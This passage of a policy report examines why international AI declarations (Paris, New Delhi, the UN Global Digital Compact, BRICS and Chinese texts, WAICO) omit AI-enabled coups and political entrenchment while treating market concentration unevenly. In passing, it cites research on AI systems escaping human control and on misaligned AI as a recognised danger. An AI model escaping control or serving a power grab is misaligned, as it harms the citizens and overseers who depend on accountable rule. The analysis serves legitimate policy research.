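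A footnote also restricts the Paris text to "civil applications and use of AI only", which it describes as the approach of the earlier summits. This excluded military robots that obey a head of state, the clearest case in the coup report. Governments may have preferred not to discuss their own armies, but they also hold separate international meetings on military AI, so the restriction could equally reflect a division of work. Either way, it leaves out the use of AI to replace soldiers, and a coup that used only civilian systems would be harder to carry out.

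Some speakers in Paris were blunter than the statement. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in remarks published by the United Nations that the power of AI "sits in the hands of a few". He then said that some companies and countries were racing ahead while most developing nations had been left out, and spoke of geopolitical divides. He was describing concentration in the market and between states, and did not warn in that passage that a government might use AI against its own citizens.

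### Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign

The available explanations give little support for the idea that the two governments refused to sign the Paris statement because of a clause that large AI companies might dislike, although both governments have strong AI industries.

The British government complained that the statement did too little. In BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a spokesperson says that Britain agreed with much of the statement, but that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address "harder questions around national security". Five months later, the minister Baroness Twycross gave the same reasons in a letter answering a question from the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). She added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Neither explanation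 mentions market concentration or suggests that the "harder questions" included coups.

Britain's reasons for refusing to sign are open to some doubt. An unnamed British government source cited by PYMNTS referred to specific language that Britain had been unable to amend, but did not identify it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it had followed Washington. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal, but its stated worry was how to reconcile environmental responsibility with the industry's growing need for energy.

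The Law Gazette noted that the United States gave no official reasons. According to CSIS, it reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. RUSI cites a report in *The Times* that Washington had insisted beforehand that the statement not refer to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The statement does not mention existential risk, but it discusses energy at length and names several UN initiatives. Neither list of reported objections includes market concentration.

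Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris is the best evidence linking the US refusal to sign the summit statement to its clause on market concentration. According to CBS News, he said the administration was troubled by reports of foreign governments "tightening the screws on U.S. tech companies". A government with that attitude might well object to a promise to avoid market concentration. But the rules Vance criticised by name were the EU's Digital Services Act, which he accused of policing speech, and its data protection law, neither of which is a competition law. The clause may have added to American dislike of the statement, but nobody has shown that it was the deciding reason for the refusal.

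Vance also said that the United States would not work with authoritarian regimes that used AI for "censorship, surveillance and propaganda", which Caroli took as a hint at China. This fits selective blame, because one of the few references in Paris to AI as a tool of political control came in a national speech and was aimed at foreign governments. China signed a statement that mentioned concentrated power only in relation to markets and digital divides.

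The Paris clause also counts against the strongest version of the company resistance explanation, which is that the big AI firms can keep all criticism of market concentration out of joint texts. The clause's wording did not change in the last days before the summit, and about 60 governments accepted it. A weaker version is still possible, because the firms had little reason to fight a vague clause that brought no new rules.

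### New Delhi's 92 endorsers

Published counts of the New Delhi declaration's endorsers differ because governments kept joining after the summit ended. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) gives the first official total, announced on 21 February, as 88 (86 countries and two international organisations). The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89. On 24 February, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91. The embassy's list includes Bangladesh but not the other two, so it probably dates from between 21 and 24 February.

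The fullest list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), also includes Colombia and brings the final total to 92, made up of 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The countries include the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. They also include Myanmar, whose army seized power in 2021. Myanmar might not have signed if the declaration had contained a sentence against coups, although there is no sign that anyone proposed one.

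The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "human rights", and it does not mention misuse or loss of control, the two dangers central to the Bletchley Declaration. Most of the text is about making AI affordable and useful through skills, scientific research, open-source applications, and infrastructure for countries that lack it. The signatories say it is important to understand "potential security aspects" and speak favourably of "industry-led voluntary measures". They also acknowledge AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources.

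The declaration uses the language of democracy differently than the leaders in Seoul did. One of its seven themes is "democratizing AI resources", and the signatories take note of a voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. Both phrases refer to giving more people and countries access to the technology. Wider access would not stop a government from entrenching itself. The signatories also promised to respect national sovereignty and national laws, which protects weaker countries from pressure by stronger ones but does not protect citizens whose own rulers abuse those laws.

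Market concentration is absent as well, even though India had co-chaired the Paris summit a year earlier. Many people still hoped that the summit would help smaller powers keep AI's benefits from being "concentrated among a handful of American and Chinese companies", according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The declaration promises access but does not mention the companies or the two countries.

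The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft of 10 February, does not mention market concentration. Apart from small language corrections, it matches the text that governments endorsed, so negotiators did not remove stronger wording in the final days. Because the draft is marked as revised, at least one earlier version existed, and objections to that version could have led to changes. Evidence from that stage would be needed to show that consensus drafting explains the omission.

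The United States refused to endorse the Paris statement, which mentioned market concentration, but endorsed the New Delhi one, which did not. That mention may have influenced the American decisions, but too much else changed between the two texts to tell. The New Delhi text also dropped references to the United Nations and diversity, both of which Washington had reportedly disliked in Paris. MeriTalk, an American publication on government technology, said the text's framing fit the Trump administration's positions, including its preference for regulating AI sector by sector.

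### What the International AI Safety Report told the summits

Governments at these meetings had scientific advice that covered market concentration and the AI divide. At Bletchley they backed a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. The British government told the UK Parliament that the report was a way to build a shared understanding of frontier AI's capabilities and risks. Governments nominate advisers to the report, but experts write it, so it is not part of the intergovernmental risk agenda.

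The interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, published for the Seoul summit in May 2024, had separate sections on market concentration and the global AI divide. The first full edition, published in January 2025, kept both. Its section on markets argues that only a few companies can afford to build the leading general-purpose models, so if institutions in finance, cybersecurity and defence all come to rely on them, a single flaw could cause failures in many places at once. This is mainly a warning about reliability, since the danger would be reduced by having a dozen suppliers or by a monopoly whose product never failed. The section on the AI divide covers the small number of countries able to do advanced AI research.

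The second edition, published in February 2026 shortly before the New Delhi summit, narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Its chapters on systemic risks cover the labour market and human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices of their own. It dropped the first edition's chapter on market concentration, and neither edition has a chapter on coups or entrenchment. The scientific advice to the summits therefore moved further from concentrated power in the year when research on AI-enabled coups expanded.

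The declarations adopted little of this advice. In Seoul, the ministers noted the interim edition and said they would support later ones. They shared its concern about the AI divide but ignored its section on market concentration. The first full edition appeared about a week before the Paris summit, where, according to RUSI, it was discussed in a back room. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration mentions the report. The experts might have influenced the Paris statement's clause on market concentration, but France had chosen the subject months earlier, and the clause does not mention shared points of failure.

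This record weakens the idea that governments left out market concentration because they were unaware of it. At Seoul, they had a report they had commissioned that listed the subject in its table of contents, and they took up only some of the report's other subjects. The same reasoning does not apply to political concentration, because the experts had not given it comparable prominence.

### Was the research too new?

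*AI-Enabled Coups* appeared in April 2025, two months after the Paris summit, so the people who drafted the first three declarations cannot have read it. But researchers had already been writing about AI, lasting dictatorship and concentrated power for years, so the newness of the idea does not fully explain why those declarations omit it.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if one project gained a large enough lead in AI to dominate the world. Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, wrote more specifically about governments in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018). It listed "robust totalitarianism" among the extreme risks and explained how lie detection, surveillance, social manipulation and autonomous weapons could support it. Dafoe also warned that power could shift from the public to elites and leaders. These risks cover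 much of what this literature now calls entrenchment.

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argued that advanced AI could preserve a set of goals exactly and run institutions that pursued them for millions of years or longer, a situation the paper calls "lock-in". Finnveden later co-wrote the coup report.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, published in June 2023 by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, discusses AI-assisted bioterrorism, AI systems that escape human control, and the concentration of power, including a totalitarian regime that AI would help to entrench. Five months later, the Bletchley signatories named misuse in biotechnology and loss of control but left out concentrated power. Since all three dangers appeared in the same paper, the age of the ideas cannot explain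 why governments adopted two of them and not the third.

The British government also addressed the economic side of power concentration in its discussion paper for the summit, *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI* (October 2023), which described market concentration as a factor that could make other AI risks worse. Newness therefore does not explain why market concentration got so little attention, even at the first summit.

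A more modest version of the explanation holds for political concentration. The idea was old, but it lacked the advocates and draft clauses that bring an idea into a negotiation. Before 2025, a diplomat looking for the subject would have found passages in longer works, mostly about what an existing dictatorship or a dominant project might do. The coup report brought a detailed account and policy proposals together in one place. Loss of control, by comparison, had a research community, famous scientists who spoke about it in public, and a host government that wanted it discussed.

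Lack of evidence does not clearly distinguish coups from loss of control. The Bletchley signatories said that the capabilities behind the risks were "not fully understood" and hard to predict. In Seoul, ministers wanted more data about highly autonomous AI but still accepted that they had to prevent its misuse or misalignment. Governments were thus willing to name a catastrophe without a documented case. If thin evidence kept coups out of the declarations, governments must have applied a stricter standard to coups than to loss of control, and that difference would itself need explaining.

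The first summit after the coup report was in New Delhi, ten months later. That can be long enough for a new concern to reach a joint declaration. In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that AI might cause human extinction, and that November, governments at Bletchley warned of catastrophic harm. The coup report never had that kind of publicity, so a slower response would not be surprising.

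The New Delhi declaration's omission of political concentration is almost no evidence that governments are overlooking it in particular, because the declaration also omits biological weapons and loss of control, which they know about. Only a declaration that lists other dangers can show whether states are passing over this one. The omission of market concentration is more informative, because about 60 governments had endorsed a phrase on it in Paris, so the phrase was not too new to use. The drafters could have left it out because of India's emphasis on access, the return of the United States or the wish for as many endorsers as possible, and the published texts don't show which of these mattered. Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva. If governments name risks again there, their declaration will be the first in the series that can show whether the research of 2025 has reached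 them.

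## The United Nations Global Digital Compact and its sentence on market power

The *Global Digital Compact* contains a clearer sentence about market power than any in the summit declarations. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 22 September 2024, nearly five months before the Paris summit. In it, governments declared that making the digital economy inclusive "requires tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power". The Compact is a non-binding agreement on internet access, data, online safety and AI, limited to non-military matters. It is an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future.

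The Compact's wording on market power became stronger between the early drafts and the final text. The UN tries to adopt such texts by consensus, which gives objectors power to weaken the wording. If that explained why concentrated power is missing from intergovernmental texts, the early drafts should have been stronger than the final one.

### A late addition

The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia, who led the negotiations as co-facilitators, released the first full text, the "zero draft", on 1 April 2024. The copy in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* has ten principles, none of which concerns concentrated power. The closest passages acknowledge unequal access to data and promise support for start-ups in developing countries.

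Critics complained within weeks. Global Partners Digital, which works on human rights online, regretted in its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024) that the draft did not refer to "combatting power concentration and market dominance". It argued, partly on political grounds, that a dominant company could leave people with fewer ways to find information and express themselves. The South Centre (2024), a research body set up by developing countries, called on the Compact to address concentrated power in the digital economy. Its critique, republished by the online magazine Bot Populi, calls this concentration "the elephant in the room" and estimates that the United States and China account for about 90% of the market value of the largest digital platforms. The South Centre had already included a section on tackling market power in *The Global Digital Compact* (2023),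 a paper it published before the draft appeared.

The sentence first appeared on 15 May, as part of a new principle labelled "Equitable" in the first revision, which Digital Watch also reproduces. Six days later, the Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of campaigners, told the co-facilitators in its *Virtual Consultation on the Global Digital Compact* (2024) that the addition had "expanded the ambition" of the Compact.

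It is less clear whether any government asked for the sentence. The most likely source is the G77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. In February, the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024) called for rules on data flows that would avoid monopolies. It also called for the principles to tackle "existing obstacles" to developing countries' access to technology, including "unilateral coercive measures", the UN term for sanctions that countries impose on their own authority. When the G77 commented on the zero draft in April, it repeated the point about obstacles but did not ask for wording on market power. The co-facilitators may have meant the new principle as a partial answer that avoided the quarrel over sanctions. In May the G77 said the co-facilitators had included several of its key points, but it did not specify which. Only campaigners are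 on record as having asked for market power to be covered in response to the zero draft, though that doesn't prove they persuaded the drafters.

Later drafts changed the sentence very little, though they changed other passages more. The second revision, in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), turned "inclusion" into "meaningful inclusion", while the analysis *The Global Digital Compact* (2024) reports that almost every paragraph of the Compact changed in some way. The third revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), dropped the principles' labels and moved the word "equitable" into the sentence, which then stayed the same until adoption.

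| Version (2024) | Market power | Concentrated data | AI and censorship | Money for AI capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | No mention | Unequal access to data | AI deception only | Global fund with a $100 million target |
| First revision, 15 May | "tackling existing concentrations" | "asymmetric concentrations of data" | Companies to reduce risks from AI-generated deception and censorship | Global fund starting with $100 million |
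| Second revision, 26 June | Kept | Kept | Kept | Global fund, no sum |
| Third revision, 11 July | Kept | Removed | Removed | An invitation to develop financing options |
| Adopted text, 22 September | Kept | No mention | No mention | A request for voluntary financing options |

### The silence procedure

On 12 July the co-facilitators sent the third revision to governments under a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a government objects by a deadline. Governments had 72 hours, according to the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3*, which also says that the General Assembly began using the procedure during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the DNS Research Federation, when a government objects, or "breaks silence", only the disputed clauses go back to negotiation.

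This procedure favours wording already in the draft, which stays unless a government objects to it. A delegation with a long list of complaints about AI bodies or internet governance might let a general principle pass. Adding a new subject at this stage is much harder, because somebody has to reopen the text to ask for it.

Governments broke the silence by the deadline of 16 July. Surasky (2024), in *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found*, lists the European Union, the G77, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand among the objectors, and Devex's *Who will control the internet* adds China and Russia. According to Surasky, the most serious objections concerned internet governance, AI governance and the arrangements for monitoring the Compact. Little else about this round is public. The *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) noted that the third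 revision, unlike earlier versions, had not been released. One official quoted by the DNS Research Federation would say only that it was fair to assume objections on "most issues of importance to us". A government may therefore have objected to the market power sentence in July, but no published account reports it.

August is better documented. The co-facilitators put a fourth revision under silence procedure on 27 August, and two days later they announced that governments had broken silence again. Surasky names Syria, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, Nicaragua and India, and lists more than 20 disputed paragraphs. The list includes the principle on the participation of states and other groups but not the one on market power.

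The sentence's adoption shows that neither the United States nor China found a general criticism of market power worth blocking in 2024. Since nobody is known to have opposed it, its adoption does not show that strong wording can be agreed over a determined objection. Governments drafting the New Delhi declaration in early 2026 could have copied this agreed UN language on market concentration. The need for consensus did not by itself rule that out, although the American government had changed in the meantime.

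Most of the disputed paragraphs survived, which counts against the claim that consensus removes contested wording. On 9 September the co-facilitators sent the Assembly a revised text that, by Surasky's comparison, changed the substance of only one paragraph. The adopted Compact still contains, for example, the disputed commitment to make laws on surveillance and encryption comply with international law. Surasky thought the Assembly might have to vote. A few objectors would probably have lost such a vote, which limited what they could demand. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* reports that more than ten states had broken silence before the summit and that Russia proposed a last-minute amendment to the Pact for the Future, but the Assembly adopted the Pact and the Compact anyway.

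### What negotiators cut

The negotiations still weakened the Compact, often by replacing specific numbers with general aims. The $100 million AI fund became a request for ideas about financing. A target of giving at least 80% of people basic digital skills became an aim of "maximum coverage".

Two cuts between the second and third revisions bore more directly on concentrated power. One removed a passage recognising that uncoordinated data regulation was contributing to "asymmetric concentrations of data and capacities to use it". That passage put some of the blame on governments' own rules, whereas the surviving sentence on market power blames nobody. This may have made the surviving sentence easier to accept, but no published account gives the reason.

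The other cut removed a reference to censorship. In the first and second revisions, governments called on technology companies to address the risks of AI-enabled "deceptive information and censorship". In the third revision and the adopted text, this became harms from "AI-enabled content". A ruler who uses AI to suppress criticism on a large scale makes it harder for opponents to organise and win power, so the reference to censorship was the closest any of these drafts came to connecting AI with entrenchment. But the clause was addressed to companies and put no limit on governments.

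The only paragraph that changed in substance in September was about governments' power to cut off the internet. Through the third revision, the drafts committed governments to keeping any restrictions on access lawful, necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory. The fourth revision removed those tests but kept a promise that restrictions would comply with international law, which the September text then removed. The September text kept a commitment to "refrain from Internet shutdowns and measures that target Internet access". Taken literally, this is stricter than before, but it gives no standard for judging the restrictions that governments impose anyway.

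These changes suggest that consensus drafting weakens limits on governments' own power more than it weakens criticism of companies. That would also fit the explanation based on governments' self-interest. Almost every government might want to restrict the internet one day, while very few have a dominant technology company to defend. Governments would object out of self-interest, and their objections would be effective because the drafters seek consensus.

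However, negotiators also cut wording that did not restrain governments' political power. In the third revision, a neighbouring principle still described the resources, carbon emissions and electronic waste involved in providing digital services, but the adopted text contains only a general promise to minimise environmental harm. The cuts to the passages on censorship and shutdowns may therefore partly reflect a wider preference for vaguer language.

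### A principle without a matching commitment

The Compact separates its principles from its "commitments and actions", and the sentence on market power is among the principles. Governments make no commitment to examine mergers, stop dominant firms from favouring their own products, or limit any company's control of chips and cloud services.

Some provisions could still help. Governments describe a good regulatory environment as one that promotes "fair competition", a phrase added in the third revision. They commit to creating conditions in which small and medium-sized businesses can "access and compete in the digital economy", which the second revision added. They also promise to develop open-source software, open AI models and open standards, which could help customers switch suppliers. A government could cite any of these to support a competition policy, but it could also fulfil them with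 training courses and grants for start-ups while the largest companies kept their market shares.

Bot Populi's *Global Digital Compact back sliding to a failed free market playbook*, a campaigners' critique of the draft Compact's fourth revision, argues that the commitments do not match the principle on market power. It calls for public funding for computing infrastructure and suggests raising the money through a tax on multinational platforms, as the UN Secretary-General had proposed. The adopted Compact instead emphasises investment in AI capacity "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy". Such investment could reduce the AI divide by giving poorer countries more access to AI. But if it came from the companies that already dominate the market, it could also make those countries more dependent on them and increase market concentration.

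The Compact's sentence on market power did not settle the matter for the Global Digital Justice Forum. In 2025 the Forum asked the drafters of another UN text, the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, to acknowledge "the consolidation of market power in the data and AI revolution".

### The advisory body's report and McNeil's criticism

While governments negotiated the Compact, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of about 40 experts, was preparing advice for the UN Secretary-General. It published an interim report in December 2023 and a final one on 19 September 2024, both called *Governing AI for Humanity*. The final report lists power concentration and technological dependency among AI's risks to the economy. It puts risks to democracy, such as damage to elections and trust, under a separate heading for politics and society. Its description of the problem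 is more specific to AI than the Compact's, but it also treats concentrated power mainly as an economic problem.

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, says that the body's 2023 report warned about a small number of corporations holding most AI capabilities, and that such concerns were "largely absent from the adopted text" of the Compact. This is accurate for the chapter on AI, where governments promised to "bridge artificial intelligence divides" and to help developing countries obtain data, computing power and skills. Those promises address concentration between states, but the chapter does not mention the dominance of AI companies.

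But the principle on market power applies to the whole Compact, and "technological capacity" can reasonably include AI models and the chips they run on. McNeil wrote "largely", which allows for this one sentence. His criticism is stronger as a criticism of the Compact's commitments, since no chapter, including the one on AI, commits governments to reducing the largest companies' control.

The available drafts give no evidence that governments struck the experts' concern from the AI chapter. None of them has a passage there on the dominance of AI companies, including the zero draft, which the co-facilitators wrote before governments began negotiating the wording. The co-facilitators knew of the advisory body's work. In the machine-generated transcript in Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024), the Zambian ambassador, Chola Milambo, tells governments on 5 April that the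 AI proposals reflect priorities from that work, among other sources. The body's final report appeared ten days after the September text and three days before adoption, too late to have much influence on the wording.

Governments accepted several of the institutions the experts favoured. The final report makes seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange on technical standards, a network for building skills, a global fund, a framework for AI data, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. The Compact creates a scientific panel and a dialogue, and asks the Secretary-General for financing options that take account of the proposed fund. The experts had named the problem, but their recommendations were mostly about knowledge, coordination and access. None would directly limit a company's market power, so governments could have adopted all seven without carrying out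 the sentence in the Compact.

### Coups and entrenchment

The sentence on market power is part of a principle about who benefits from the digital economy. The rest of the principle is a promise to distribute benefits fairly and not to worsen inequality or hold back sustainable development. "Market power" refers to market concentration, while "technological capacity" could also cover concentration between states. Neither refers to the concentration of political power. Global Partners Digital's argument about market dominance and freedom of expression would have linked companies' power to political life, but the drafters used only the economic argument.

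Governments also promised in the Compact to "protect the integrity of democratic processes". That phrase had been in a passage about disinformation and hate speech since the zero draft. It could cover a leader who uses AI to deceive voters, but not one who replaces disobedient officials with AI or cancels an election.

Global Partners Digital also made a request that came closer to political concentration. It wanted the Compact to specify which AI systems governments should stop using because they could not be operated in line with human rights law, and suggested biometric identification and social scoring systems. Such a list would have restricted tools that a government could use to entrench itself. The adopted text includes the wording on market power that the organisation had requested, but no such list. This difference fits the idea that governments protect their own freedom of action.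 However, a list of banned uses is also far more specific than a sentence of principle, and specific promises did badly throughout the negotiations.

None of the available drafts mentions coups or entrenchment, so there is no sign that negotiators removed either subject to reach consensus. The co-facilitators could have left them out because they expected objections, but they may never have considered them. *AI-Enabled Coups* appeared seven months after the Compact's adoption, and the campaigners who pressed the co-facilitators about concentrated power in 2024 were mainly worried about companies and rich countries.

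## How BRICS and China describe concentration

The *Global Digital Compact* blamed nobody for concentrated market power. China and its partners in BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa, have an obvious target in American companies, which lead in AI. If states name only the concentration that benefits their rivals, these governments would attack American dominance and not mention the power of their own rulers. They do leave out their own rulers, but they attack American dominance mostly in speeches, and the jointly adopted texts are much milder.

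### "A few actors"

In July 2025, BRICS leaders meeting in Rio de Janeiro adopted the BRICS *Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Near the end, they warned that artificial general intelligence could worsen inequality and create "new forms of technological dependence" if "concentrated in the hands of a few actors". The argument that AI could enable a coup also starts from very powerful AI in a few hands, but the leaders drew only economic conclusions. "Actors" could mean companies or countries, so the warning covers concentration both in markets and among countries.

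Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was more pointed than the joint statement. In a speech quoted in D'Auria's *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*, he said that AI must not become a privilege for "a handful of countries" or a tool of manipulation for millionaires. The joint statement contains neither phrase. The remark about manipulation connects private wealth to political influence.

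The market provisions are general enough to apply to BRICS countries' own companies. The leaders supported rules that "encourage competition" and opposed technical standards that keep smaller companies out. They also wanted to avoid barriers to AI supply chains, wording that applies as well to Chinese export licences for refined minerals as to American controls on chip exports. China accepted language that others could quote against it, which suggests that blaming its rivals was not its only aim.

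The statement devotes much more text to the rights of states than to limits on their power. Leaders affirmed every country's right to make its own rules within its jurisdiction and to build "technological autonomy", while upholding fundamental rights. They worried that fake content could incite "social unrest" and undermine trust in public institutions, which presents the state as the victim. They also wanted humans to keep "ultimate authority and oversight" over AI but didn't specify which humans, so robots that obeyed only a president would meet that condition. The guidelines apply only to non-military uses.

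### China's speeches and its action plan

Later that month, Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI was in danger of becoming a "monopoly". Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* interpreted this as a reference to a few Western technology giants. The conference then published a plan that does not contain the word "monopoly".

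None of the thirteen points in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions monopoly or hegemony. The plan calls on countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", respect national sovereignty and help developing countries in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". It criticizes countries that withhold technology, without naming them. It also asks "leading countries in AI", which surely include China, to set up joint laboratories and infrastructure with developing countries.

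The plan favours the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources but does not define what is sensitive. This weakens its case against export controls, because the United States could defend its restrictions on advanced chips by calling the chips sensitive.

The plan's only point about governments' own use of AI encourages public bodies to become "leaders and pacesetters" in adopting it, particularly in health care, education and transport. The plan calls for regular safety assessments and strict privacy protection, but sets no limit on who may command these systems or for what purpose. Hospital software is very different from a tool for entrenching power, and many democracies give their civil services similar advice. Still, this point could have mentioned the abuse of AI by officials.

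Chinese diplomats were blunter elsewhere. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers" at the UN Security Council in September 2025, a clear reference to American export controls. China also warned that AI governance could become a game for a "club of wealthy nations". According to the commentary *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, China has described the controls as an attempt to maintain technological hegemony, a word that appears in neither the BRICS statement nor the action plan.

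### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an international body Li had proposed in his 2025 speech. It will have its headquarters in Shanghai. By 9 November it had 38 founding members, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, which takes effect after three ratifications.

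Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the agreement article by article. The organisation's purposes are to make AI available to all, build a "non-discriminatory environment" for its development, bridge the AI divide and address AI risks collectively. It covers only civilian AI. "Non-discriminatory" is a mild complaint about countries that restrict access to technology, but the purposes name no country or company. Nothing in his account concerns a government's power over its own citizens. Ludovika, a Hungarian publication, observed that none of the statements on WAICO discussed human rights.

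WAICO is open to every state and sets no membership criteria. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists Myanmar and Sudan, where armies seized power in 2021, and Venezuela, Davidson's example of a democracy that slid into authoritarian rule. It also lists Brazil, South Africa and Senegal, which hold competitive elections. Many technical organisations admit any state, so open membership does not show that the founders wanted to protect coup leaders, but a clause against coups would have embarrassed several members.

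WAICO could in principle adopt such a clause over their objections. Its Council seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting if that fails. With 29 members, the quorum would be 20, and 14 votes would be enough if only 20 members attended and all of them voted. The need for consensus will therefore be a weaker excuse for omissions from WAICO's future decisions.

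The day after the signing, Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and wanted to prevent a "new historical injustice" to developing countries. He did not name the United States, but PBS reported the speech as a rebuke to American curbs on sharing technology. UN Secretary-General António Guterres was more even-handed, telling the same audience that neither "a handful of countries" nor "a handful of companies" could govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His remark about countries could also apply to China, which is among the leading countries in AI.

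Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) contains the phrase that sounds most like political concentration, in a call for urgent action on the "unfair distribution of power". The stated aim is for Global South countries to benefit equally from AI, so the phrase refers to power between states. The statement names terrorists, extremists and organised criminals as deliberate abusers of AI. It asks leading AI companies to be prudent and install guardrails, but does not object to their size.

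The chair's statement also covers two subjects that the 2025 plan did not mention, AI agents and the threat that frontier models pose to critical infrastructure. China could evidently add new dangers to its conference agenda within a year. *AI-Enabled Coups* had been public for fifteen months by then, so newness alone is a weak explanation for why the statement omits the subject. Thin evidence is a better explanation, since agents were already on sale but nobody had documented an AI-enabled coup.

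### Pax Silica

The American counterpart is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes its aim as securing supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths, the metals used in many electronic components. After a second summit in June 2026, it had 24 signatories, including the European Union. That summit also produced a pro-growth statement on AI opportunity, which the United States and 34 other countries signed.

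If each side blames selectively, American partners should worry here about what China controls. The choice of materials fits, because China dominates the refining of rare earths and an effort to secure them most obviously concerns Chinese supply. Each side has thus taken up the dependence that hurts it, Beijing on chips and Washington on minerals. Tanner and colleagues report no criticism of American companies' dominance in either document, and no mention of coups or entrenchment, though their short briefing could have left out a minor clause.

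| Text | Closest wording to concentrated power | Whose power | Rulers' power at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS statement, July 2025 | AGI in the hands of "a few actors" | Unnamed companies or countries | Not mentioned |
| China's action plan, July 2025 | "Technology barriers"; the AI divide | Unnamed countries that withhold technology | No limits; public bodies to lead in using AI |
| Pax Silica declaration, December 2025 | Secure supply chains | Nobody named in Tanner and colleagues' account | None reported |
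| AI opportunity statement, June 2026 | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | The AI divide; "non-discriminatory environment" | Nobody named in Magliveras's account | None reported |
| Chair's statement, July 2026 | "Unfair distribution of power" | Unnamed, but between countries | Not mentioned |

China wrote the two conference documents as host, without negotiating them with other governments, so strictly speaking they fall outside the intergovernmental risk agenda. They are useful because a host can write more freely than a group. Even so, China used the word "monopoly" in Li's speech but in neither document.

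American officials have been as selective as Chinese ones, but more open about their own country's power. CSIS reports that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the Security Council, and that the administration's AI plan complained of growing Chinese Communist Party influence over international bodies. A presidential order of July 2025 made continued American technological dominance an explicit goal. The administration treated that dominance as an achievement and saw danger only in dominance by others.

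### Where selective blame falls short

The Chinese and BRICS texts contain no warning that an American president could use AI to escape Congress and the courts, or that the head of an American laboratory could capture the government, although either warning would embarrass Washington. American officials have come closer to making such accusations, as when Vice President Vance used a speech in Paris to attack authoritarian regimes for using AI for censorship and surveillance. Selective blame is probably not the main reason that coups and entrenchment are missing, because governments that blame selectively should at least accuse their rivals of them.

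Non-intervention explains better than selective blame why political concentration goes unmentioned even when a rival might be guilty of it. A government that insists on sovereignty and on respect for different "social systems", as the chair's statement does, would invite questions about its own system if it commented on how Americans are ruled. Self-interest could produce the same restraint. Selective blame does account reasonably well for which dependence each side complains about.

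### Dependence on foreign technology

Dependence on foreign technology is a real problem for poorer states, whatever the large ones want, and this is the best reply to the charge of selective blame. Argüello (2026), writing for the NPSGlobal Foundation, points out that most states will have to buy or license military AI rather than develop it, and will find it hard to do so "without importing dependency and eroding their sovereignty". A supplier, or the supplier's government, could withdraw the system in a crisis. Civilian users face the same danger. Cameron Kerry, one of Tanner's co-authors, argued in July 2026 that the Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models had badly damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

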